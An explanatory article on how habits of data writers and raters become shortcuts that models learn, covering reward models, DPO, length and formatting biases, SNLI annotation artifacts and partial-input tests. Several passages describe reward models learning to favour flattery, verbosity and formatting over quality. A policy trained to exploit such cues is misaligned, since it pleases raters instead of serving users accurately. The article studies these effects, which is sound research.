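# How the habits of people who produce training and feedback data become learnable shortcuts

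## What training and feedback data are, and what counts as a shortcut

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour. Engineers collect many examples, adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit them, and then use the model on new cases. Feedback data are training data in which someone records whether a model's output was good, or which of two outputs was better. The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict ordinary text, then learn to imitate written examples of good answers, and then learn from judgements of answers that they or similar models have produced.

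People write and select many of these examples and make the judgements, and they bring their habits to the work. One writer uses "not" whenever a sentence has to be false. A rater short of time assumes a long answer is a careful one. Such a habit does little harm in a single record, but a model trained on a hundred thousand records can learn it. If the habit coincides with the right answer often enough, the model can do well on its training data by following the habit and ignoring the task.

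### Who produces the data

Data producers are people whose writing, photographs, selections or ratings end up in a dataset. Raters judge model answers, usually by choosing the better of two.

For a long time the typical data producer was a crowdworker, who did short online tasks for a small payment each, and such work still exists. Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, was paid by the task for jobs from the data company Invisible Technologies, including anonymising images and flagging incorrect language. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the working conditions of data workers in the United States.

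Specialists became a larger part of the trade during 2026. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms that offer professionals $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work, demonstrate how they approach a problem or evaluate a model's answers. One of these platforms, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026), or roughly $130 each on average.

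The same person may write, select and judge data. Khaleda Khan, another journalist the Reuters Institute interviewed, spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts of speech in many accents, checking AI-generated videos for errors and marking phrases in the chatbot's answers that sounded unnatural. Workers add their own wording to the data when they correct a transcript, but when they check a video, they decide whether somebody else's work stays in.

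Companies also shape the data. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a contract of about half a million dollars under which a vendor delivers judgements in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions for the raters, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The finished dataset therefore reflects what the raters thought, what they were told to consider, and which data the buyer kept.

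Unpaid chatbot users and models also judge answers. Users sometimes see two answers side by side and click on the one they prefer, and on the public comparison site Arena they can also declare a tie. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a judgement by a leading model. Models have also largely replaced people in writing example answers. The shift is less complete for preference judgements, since the leading laboratories still treat data from human raters as an advantage over their competitors. Researchers have found that models used as judges favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

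### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A labelled example pairs an input with the output that a data producer considers correct, such as a photograph with the word "heron". Many requests, such as one for advice on a difficult letter, have no single correct output. But most people can tell a good reply from a poor one, and they find this far easier than writing a good one, so developers collect comparisons of replies.

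A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater chose. The chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. On some interfaces, raters also rate how much better it is, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without a tie. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple choice before training, so slight and strong preferences look the same in the data.

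A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score that predicts raters' choices. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and 0 gives 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

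For each pair, the training program takes the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice and uses its negative logarithm as a penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, whatever the rater's reasons were. The program then changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

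The policy is the language model that developers train to produce answers with a high reward. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow requests, collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the policy towards answers that score well. No human looks at most of these answers, because the reward model scores them in place of the raters. If it scores some kind of answer too highly, training pushes the policy to produce more answers of that kind.

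Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen earlier copy of the model. Training the policy to score chosen answers above rejected ones therefore also fits an implicit reward model, and the policy can learn a habit in the preference pairs through it, just as it can through a separate reward model.

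### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a feature of the data that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Suppose a developer wants a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The word "superb" is a cue for "positive". If every review copied from a fan site is favourable, the site's name is also a cue for "positive".

A shortcut is a cue that the model relies on even though the label was not meant to measure it. The model fails when the correlation between the cue and the label changes. For example, a model that has learned the name of the fan site will misclassify a hostile review published there. Until then its accuracy may look excellent, because the test reviews probably came from the same places as the training reviews. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "spurious correlations" for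 the corresponding fault in behaviour, in which actions earn reward because they usually accompany the real objective, although they have no value in themselves.

Many habits never become cues. If a writer uses British spelling in every example, positive or negative, the spelling doesn't help predict the label. But if a manager assigns most of the negative examples to that writer and most of the positive ones to an American colleague, the spelling becomes a cue, even though neither writer has changed how they write.

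Authorship works as a cue in real preference data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people talked to 21 different language models and scored the answers. The training input didn't name the model behind an answer, but each model has a recognisable style. The strongest predictor of the reward models' performance was which models had written the two answers being compared. The reward models favoured answers from particular models, generally the ones people also liked. On pairs outside their training data, they did substantially worse when the person had rejected an answer from a usually favoured model, which is the kind of failure that defines a shortcut. The experiments used a small model with about a billion parameters, but a reduced rerun with a larger model from the same family led to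 the same conclusions.

Some datasets are built so that knowing which model wrote an answer is enough to predict its label. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answers are presumably better nearly every time. But every habit of phrasing that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label, and the pairs do not show which differences matter.

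### Random error, taste and habit

Raters disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. These disagreements have at least three possible causes, which need to be handled differently.

Random error occurs when a rater's finger slips, or when a rater picks at random between two answers that seem equally good. It doesn't favour any kind of answer, so more data averages it out, though collecting that data costs money. If 100 raters choose at random between two equal answers, the share that picks A will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%; with 10,000 raters, it will typically be within about half a point. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random error because it predicts probabilities rather than certain choices.

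Differences of taste do not average out in this way, because nobody has made a mistake. Say 70 out of 100 raters want a brief answer to a medical question and 30 want a full explanation. Collecting more votes will only confirm that split. A single reward model will score the brief answer about 0.85 higher for everyone, so the policy will serve the majority and disappoint the rest. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal as an open question. The answer depends on whom the model is for, and no statistical correction can decide that.

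A systematic habit, or shared bias, pushes many raters the same way for a reason unrelated to what the label should measure. For example, raters who mistake length for thoroughness will tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers. If this habit adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score, that answer will win about 62% of the time. Ten thousand more votes from such raters will bring the estimate closer to 62%, not to the 50% that equal quality implies, so adding raters does not remove the bias.

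Taste and habit can look exactly alike in a table of votes, because both show up as a stable majority. The purpose of the label separates them. A liking for long answers is part of the result if a company wants to know which answers people enjoy, but a source of error if it wants to know which are accurate. It can also help to ask whether a rater would make the same choice after checking both answers more closely. A rater who wants detail will pick the longer one again, whereas a rater who mistook length for care may switch.

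Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI judges are low-noise and high-bias. This comparison is plausible because a single model repeats its leanings across all its judgements, while human judgements come from many different people. Human preference data still contain some bias, however. Lambert's textbook lists verbosity, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer as known sources, and a habit that most people share does not cancel out when their judgements are combined.

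### What a record can and cannot show

Ecologists have long had to work with records of this kind. A botanical database may hold hundreds of sightings of a plant, most of them beside roads. The plant may thrive there, or it may grow everywhere and be seen mostly near roads because botanists travel by car. Two map squares could each have ten sightings even if one holds 100 plants, of which passers-by reported a tenth, and the other holds 20, of which they reported half.

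Every record depends on both the state of the world (here, the number of plants) and the observation process, which is everything that determines whether and how a fact gets recorded. The observation process includes where people went, what they noticed, and what they thought worth reporting. A learner that has only the records cannot separate the effects of the two without further information.

Preference pairs have the same structure. Suppose a rater picks an answer that looks thorough, with headings and a long list of considerations. The answer may have been better, or the rater may have had only forty seconds and judged it by appearance. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score that best predicts the rater's choices is the answer's quality plus whatever the rater's habit adds. A quality advantage of 0.5 with no habit therefore fits the votes exactly as well as equal quality with a habit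 worth 0.5. Telling these apart requires information from outside the votes, such as an expert's check of whether the listed considerations were correct.

The observation process also includes decisions made long before a rater sees an answer. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times on different random portions of the data, so that each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. The gap between the two sets of predictions shows how much the model had to memorise a pair to get it right. In Community, the second dataset they studied, the gap was large for people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their command of English or the topics they raised, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers organised to include more people with less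 schooling.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised this trait of the users through their prompts and preferences. The trait may reflect taste, if people with less schooling want different things from a chatbot, or it may reflect how the data was collected, if the second wave reached an unusual set of people. Nearly everyone with that level of schooling arrived in the second wave, so the votes fit either explanation. People with the same schooling from the first wave would provide a comparison, but the dataset has hardly any.

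## Why a model learns a habit instead of the task

A model can learn a shortcut even from raters who make no mistakes. Suppose raters don't care about length and always choose the better answer, which happens to be the longer one in 65% of pairs. Suppose the model can work out which answer is better in only half of the pairs. In the other half, the difference is something it cannot check, such as whether a dose is correct, and there too the longer answer is better 65% of the time.

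The model gets all of the easy half right. If it guesses on the hard half, it gets 50% of that half right and scores 75% overall. If it picks the longer answer on the hard half instead, it scores 82.5%. Test pairs from the same source will show the same 7.5-point gain. But if a developer then uses the model on requests for summaries, where the longer answer is better in only 35% of pairs, the same rule scores 67.5%, 7.5 points worse than guessing.

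These averages don't show where the errors occur. On hard pairs where the short answer is better, the rule is always wrong, whereas a guess would be right half the time. Such pairs make up 17.5% of the original data and 32.5% of the summaries.

The rule also lowers the average training penalty on the hard pairs, from 0.69 to 0.65. The Bradley-Terry penalty on those pairs is lowest when the model scores the longer answer 0.62 higher, because sigmoid(0.62) is 65%. On the summaries, the same 0.62 bonus raises the average penalty to 0.83.

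Using length as a cue adds (1 − k) × (p − 0.5) to the model's accuracy, where k is the share of pairs in which the model can judge quality and p is the share in which the longer answer is better. If p is 0.65, a model that can judge 90% of pairs gains only 1.5 points from length, and a model that can judge all of them gains nothing. A cue therefore helps most when quality is hard to judge from the text and the cue is easy to detect. Habits often produce cues of this kind, since a reader needs medical knowledge to check a dose but none to see that an answer has headings.

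Training also favors easy cues. Each pair changes the model's weights in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the rejected answer. That probability is 50% at the start, but only 5% once the model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher. If that lead comes from length alone, the model will learn little from the pair about what made the answer better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, cite earlier research on ordinary classifiers in which training fitted the easier features first and neglected the harder ones, an effect called gradient starvation.

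### When a cue gets no weight

A model can learn to give no weight to a cue, such as answer length, even when that cue correlates strongly with quality. Suppose the model receives an exact measurement of each answer's quality. The raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores that depend only on quality, and the model uses the same formula. With unlimited data and enough training to reach the optimum, the model gives length a weight of exactly zero, however closely length follows quality, as long as the two are not perfectly correlated. Once the model has the quality measurement, length adds no information about the raters' choices, so any weight on it would make the predictions worse.

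Real reward models fall short of this ideal in several ways. Most importantly, a reward model has only the text and must estimate quality from it. Its formula may also not match how raters judge. If raters mind the first factual error a great deal and the fifth hardly at all, a model that subtracts the same amount for every error will misjudge some pairs, and taking length into account may help correct those mistakes. Engineers also usually stop training early or keep the model close to its starting point, so it may never reach the optimum.

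When raters do favour long answers, length helps predict their choices even if the model measures quality exactly, so making it better at assessing the text would not remove the bias.

### How much weight a cue gets

Moya and colleagues derived a formula for the weight. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features, which are either core or spurious. Core features determine how good the answer is. Spurious features do not affect how good it is but may correlate with it in the training data. (The paper calls core features "causal"; the term "core" comes from a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*.) The theory assumes that changing only the spurious features does not change people's preferences, so it concerns raters without a habit of their own.

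Two further assumptions make the mathematics tractable. The first is that the policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. The second is that differences in score stay small, so a straight line can replace the curved sigmoid function. The line is accurate at a difference of 1, where it gives a probability of 75% and the sigmoid gives 73%, but less accurate at 2, where it gives 100% and the sigmoid gives 88%.

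At the first training step, the weight on each feature changes in proportion to the feature's value in the chosen answer minus its value in the rejected answer, averaged over all pairs. In the worked example, this difference for the length feature is +1 when the chosen answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The average is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, so length gains weight from the first step.

Later steps can strengthen this weight or remove it. For one core and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious feature at the end of training is

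w = (2/β) × (C·m_s − X·m_c) / (C·S − X²)

Here m_c and m_s are the average differences in the core and spurious features, C and S are the averages of the squared differences, and X is the average product of the two differences. The constant β multiplies the logarithm in DPO's score. With more features, matrices replace these numbers.

A spurious cue can enter the formula in two ways. Moya and colleagues call the first mean spurious bias, where the cue predicts the winner on average, so m_s is not zero. The second is correlation leakage, where the cue correlates with differences in quality, so X is not zero. They prove that in either case the cue gets some weight unless the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. The proof doesn't depend on what the cue is, which supports the approach of *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), which treats wordiness,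 an agreeable tone and flattery as one problem.

The worked example shows what the cancellation means. Let the core feature be 1 in pairs where the model can judge quality and 0 in the rest. Then m_c and C both equal k, X is 0.3k and S is 1, and the formula becomes

w = (2/β) × 0.3(1 − k) / (1 − 0.09k)

With β set to 1, the weight on length is 0.60 if the model can never judge quality, 0.31 if it can in half the pairs, and 0.07 if it can in 90%. These values are approximate because some of the score differences are too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate. If the model can always judge quality, the two terms cancel and the weight is zero.

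If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and attend only to core features, longer answers win exactly as often as their quality implies. C·m_s then equals X·m_c, and the weight on length disappears. Moya and colleagues treat this exact cancellation as a coincidence. It would be one if the averages could take any values, but raters like these tie the averages together. An accompanying essay, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* (2026), claims that a model will put weight on how good an answer looks even if the preference data are unlimited and match the answers' true quality perfectly. That happens only if something else is imperfect, such as the model's estimate of quality. In practice something nearly always is, so the claim probably holds for real language models, though for a narrower reason than the theorem suggests.

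Because of the minus sign in the formula, a cue that correlates with quality can still get a negative weight, which the word "leakage" obscures. Suppose longer answers are better on average but win only half the time, perhaps because raters dislike reading them. Then m_s is zero, X is positive, and length gets a negative weight. If the model measures quality well, a cue's correlation with quality does not by itself make the model favour the cue. In the worked example, length gets a positive weight because it stands in for the quality that the model cannot measure.

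One of Moya and colleagues' simulations came close to the ideal case. The simulated raters used only core features, and the model could observe those features directly. The weights on the spurious features still rose well above the value given by the formula, then drifted down but remained above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation. The rise and fall of the weights also suggests that a developer who stops training partway may keep a cue that further training would have weakened.

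### Why more data of the same kind does not help

In the formula, the weight depends on averages over the source of the data, not on the number of pairs. More pairs from that source only make the estimates of those averages more precise, just as more votes from raters who share a bias only confirm the bias.

Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in a new setting into two parts. The estimation term comes from having a finite training sample. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as much data about halves it. The shift term is the gap between the best model for the training source and the best model for the new setting, and collecting more pairs from the training source does not reduce it.

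The harm the cue does depends on the new setting. If quality differences stay the same on average, the training objective changes, to a first approximation, by β/2 times the weight on the cue times the change in m_s. In the worked example, m_s goes from +0.3 to −0.3 when the developer moves to summaries. If m_s had stayed at +0.3, the reliance on length would have done no damage and nobody would have noticed it. If the correlation disappears without reversing, the cue no longer pushes in a consistent direction, but it still adds noise to the scores.

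The same pattern appeared in a neural network, where the theory's assumptions do not hold. Moya and colleagues passed core and spurious features through a fixed random network and trained a model on the scrambled output. They then tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, half the accuracy of guessing, and stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The design strongly favored the shortcut, because the random noise in each core feature was as large as the variation in quality, while one spurious feature followed quality almost exactly.

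They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better for the traveller. Details such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees did not, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The model chose correctly in 92% of test pairs of the same kind, in 74% when the correlation was absent, and in 64% when it was reversed. It still did better than chance with the correlation reversed, so it had learned something about what makes a hotel better. But to judge a hotel properly, it had to work out how price, distance and the other relevant features combined for a particular traveller, whereas in training the size of the lobby would usually give the same answer.

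A correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than the 65% in the worked example, and real preference data rarely contain one that strong. These experiments show that the mechanism works outside the linear theory, but they do not measure the size of its effect in a commercial dataset. Adding a different kind of data did help in the hotel experiment. Ties, which are pairs of about equally good answers that differ in the cue, raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 87%.

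### How little imbalance is enough

Researchers have measured the effect of small imbalances by adding biased pairs to a dataset. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They kept pairs with a clear difference in score and deleted every example that contained bold text or lists. They then took answers that did contain one of these formats, made an otherwise identical copy of each without it, and added the pairs to the dataset with the formatted version labelled as the winner.

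They trained a reward model on the mixture, then tested it on 200 more pairs per format, built the same way. An unbiased model should pick the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Picks bold text | Picks lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the first change for bold text could be chance. The rise to 88% and the 20-point jump for lists after the smallest addition are too large to be chance. The reward model may also have slightly favored bold text before it was trained on any biased pairs. Zhang and colleagues had removed bold text from the preference data, so any such tendency probably came from the language model they started with.

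*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure a year later with a newer language model. Of the 71,600 training pairs, 0.7% (about 500) falsely favoured bold text and 1.4% (about 1,000) falsely favoured lists. The standard reward model then chose bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues had found 83.0% and 80.0% with the same two proportions of biased pairs combined. When Li and colleagues removed the format-biased examples, the figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, which suggests that those examples caused the bias.

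The biased pairs made up less than one in a hundred, but their share of the whole dataset is a misleading measure of their effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they were the only pairs in which bold text appeared, so all the evidence about bold text pointed the same way. The answers in each of these pairs were otherwise identical, so the model could lower its penalty only by giving weight to the format. The biased pairs also appeared regularly during training. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs, so a dose of 0.7% meant nearly one biased pair per batch on average.

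The test answers differed only in format, so even a tiny bonus for bold text was enough to decide the comparison. A figure of 89% means that the bonus was nearly always positive, but it doesn't measure the bonus's size. The high percentages therefore don't mean that the reward model would prefer a bad answer in bold to a good one in plain text.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often a cue overrides quality. They inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." at the start of some answers in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They varied how many pairs contained it and how often it appeared in the chosen answer. To test the reward model, they added the sentence to rejected answers and checked whether the model still preferred the better answers.

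When the sentence appeared in 80% of pairs, and in the chosen answer in 70% of those, accuracy fell from 86.4% on ordinary test pairs to 79.7% on the altered ones. When it appeared in only 20% of pairs, with the same 70:30 split, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.1%. With an even split, accuracy fell by about one to two points. When the sentence appeared mostly in rejected answers, the model learned to score answers containing it lower. This made the altered pairs easier, and accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.7% when the sentence was in 80% of pairs.

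These losses are much smaller than the format results might suggest, although the sentence appeared in up to 80% of pairs and the biased formatting in only about 1%. If the sentence carries no other information, a 70:30 split justifies a bonus of at most about 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which can reverse a comparison only when the better answer leads by less than that. Preference data collected from people probably resemble this experiment more than the formatting one, because the answers usually differ in quality as well as style, and a habit seldom favors the same kind of answer every time.

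Li and colleagues also report that a model favoured long answers even though its training data seemed to favour shorter ones. In Skywork-Preference-80K, another public dataset, the chosen texts average 623 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. A standard reward model trained on this dataset still tended to score longer answers higher on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.53. The researchers conclude that standard training is itself prone to picking up such patterns, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A few very long rejected answers could raise the average even if longer answers won most of the time, the starting model may already have favoured length, and the longer answers in the benchmark may really have been better. A test on answers that differ only in length would distinguish the last explanation from the others.

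### Whether the training method matters

Moya and colleagues show that their analysis covers both DPO and the training of a separate reward model, so switching from one to the other does not remove the incentive to use a cue. The theory does not extend to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. That training data contains no rejected answers, so the model may copy a habit that all the examples share even if it has nothing to do with answer quality.

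In 2025 experiments, researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. They set the spurious correlation in the training data at 10% or 90% and tested two kinds of flaw, ambiguous features and too narrow a range of examples. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. DPO and KTO held up relatively well on mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a lot of context.

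No training method was the most robust in every case. This would be expected if a cue's value depends on how well the model can judge the task without it, because that varies between tasks even when the training method stays the same. To find out whether a model trained with a given method will learn a particular habit, a developer has to test it on the task in question, using examples where the habit no longer predicts the right answer.

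## Habits of people who write and photograph training examples

The best-documented writing habits are those of the roughly 2,500 crowdworkers who wrote sentences for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premises are photo captions, and the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure.

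### How a writing task produces a cue

Each worker saw a caption, without the photo, and wrote three alternatives to it. One had to be definitely true of the photo (labelled entailment), one might be true (neutral) and one had to be definitely false (contradiction). The workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, so anything they did more often for one label than for the others became a cue to that label.

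In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used word counts to identify workers' most common strategies. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker generalised, writing that there were at least three people on the dock. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose, writing that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the false sentence, the worker used a negation, writing that she was not taking money for any of her sticks.

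These are quick, reliable ways to do what the instructions ask, because a vaguer statement is still true, a photo seldom shows why somebody is doing something, and one word is enough to make a sentence false. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an example in which "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Workers also often wrote that people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, and they probably changed many of the dogs in the captions to cats. Sentence length was also correlated with the label. Neutral sentences had a median of nine words, presumably because of the added details, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

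These habits did not make the labels wrong. Bowman and colleagues had other workers relabel about 57,000 of the pairs, and the majority agreed with the original writer in 91% of cases. The problem is how words are distributed across the labels, so checking pairs one at a time can't reveal it.

Even a rare habit can produce a strong cue. Suppose workers put "not" into 6% of contradictions, 1% of neutral sentences and 1% of entailed sentences. Among 300 sentences, 100 of each kind, eight contain "not" and six of those are contradictions, so the word predicts contradiction with 75% accuracy. On its own it helps with fewer than 3% of sentences, but a model can combine thousands of such words. Real cues are often stronger. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that 99.7% of SNLI training sentences containing "Nobody" were contradictions, 91% of those containing "vacation" were neutral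 and 79% of those containing "outdoors" were entailed.

### Predicting the label without the premise

Researchers use a partial-input test to measure how much these habits reveal about the labels. They delete the premise from every example, train a new model on the remaining hypotheses and labels, and test it on hypotheses it has not seen. They then compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. Without the premise, the hypothesis usually doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, so the model should do little better than the baseline.

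Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor whose premises come from many genres, it got 53.9% right, compared with 35.4%. The researchers conclude that the workers' habits are enough to classify two-thirds of SNLI, but that share includes lucky guesses. If a cue determines the classifier's answer correctly in some examples and it guesses at random among three labels in the rest, 67% accuracy means that cues give the right label in about half of the examples. The same calculation gives about 31% for MultiNLI.

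Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test with a neural network on ten datasets, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 60.0% | 66.6% |
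| JOCI | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| ADD-1 | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Existing or generated text, labelled by people | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Converted automatically from another dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Converted automatically from another dataset | 57.5% | 61.1% |
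| DPR | Converted automatically from another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. It gained 35 and 20 points on the two whose workers wrote examples to fit a given label, and SPR was the only other dataset with a gain of similar size. A program built SPR's sentences from templates, so a cue can arise without a human writer. The baseline matters because even high accuracy can reflect no learning of cues, as on ADD-1, where 85% was no better than giving the same answer every time.

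### What the test can and cannot establish

A high score from a partial-input model shows that the data contain a cue, but a model trained on the full pairs may not rely on that cue, because it can also use the rest of the input.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for such reliance by splitting the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues built a stricter hard set, in which every cue they had identified in the hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. InferSent, a model from 2017, scored 97.2% on their easy set and 58.9% on the hard one. RoBERTa, from 2019, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. A model that followed only those cues would have got every hard example wrong, so both models had also learned something else. The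 gap between their easy and hard scores may come from the cues, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) avoided much of this problem by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise. They chose 300 SNLI examples that simple models could label from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the premise put the girl in a green field, and became true when they changed the field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and get nearly every edited example wrong, but RoBERTa got about 73% right.

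RoBERTa's accuracy was 90% when an edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% when an edit turned a neutral sentence into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, which overlooks the 42% result. RoBERTa may still have treated an added detail as a sign of neutrality even when the premise confirmed it, or these edits may have been harder to judge.

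Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced each premise with one from a random other example, so the two sentences were unrelated and the correct label was almost always neutral. A model that answers "contradiction" both before and after the swap is probably relying on the hypothesis. Across ten datasets and four kinds of task, the models didn't always use the available cues, and how much they used them depended mainly on the dataset. When GPT-3 was given more examples of a task in its prompt, it responded less to the swap, even though its test accuracy rose.

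A low score on the partial-input test is just as easy to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made three copies of every SNLI example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. Each hypothesis appeared equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance, while a model given the premise too could get the answer from it.

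Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real data. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% of SNLI right, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera", for example, the model correctly labelled the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in the captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues count this as a fault in the data, since one noun looks useless to a human reader. The association could also be seen as knowledge of the world, because children do tend to smile at cameras, but it isn't the inference the task was meant to test.

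The four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found no gain were also the four smallest, with about 10,000 examples or fewer, so their model may have had too little data to find the cues. At least one of the four, SICK, did contain some. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and applied it to SICK and MultiNLI. For each label, they measured how often the model ranked a random example with that label above a random example without it, which is 50% for a model that guesses. The average was about 63% on SICK and about the same on MultiNLI, so different groups of workers shared some habits.

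On JOCI, whose hypotheses were generated by programs, the cues from SNLI were almost useless (51%) and those from MultiNLI were misleading (46%). A full model trained on MultiNLI got only 41% of JOCI right. Reweighting the training data to balance the cues raised this to 46–49%.

The equivalent test for preference data shows the model the two answers without the prompt. A high score is less alarming here, because a fluent, well-organised answer may be better whatever the question was. The score still shows how often a model could predict raters' choices without checking whether the answer fits the question.

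### Recognising the writer

Individual writers have habits too, and these matter most when a few people write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* MultiNLI had about 400,000 examples written by 380 workers. OpenBookQA had 5,457 multiple-choice questions written by 84 workers, and CommonsenseQA had 11,096 written by 132. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

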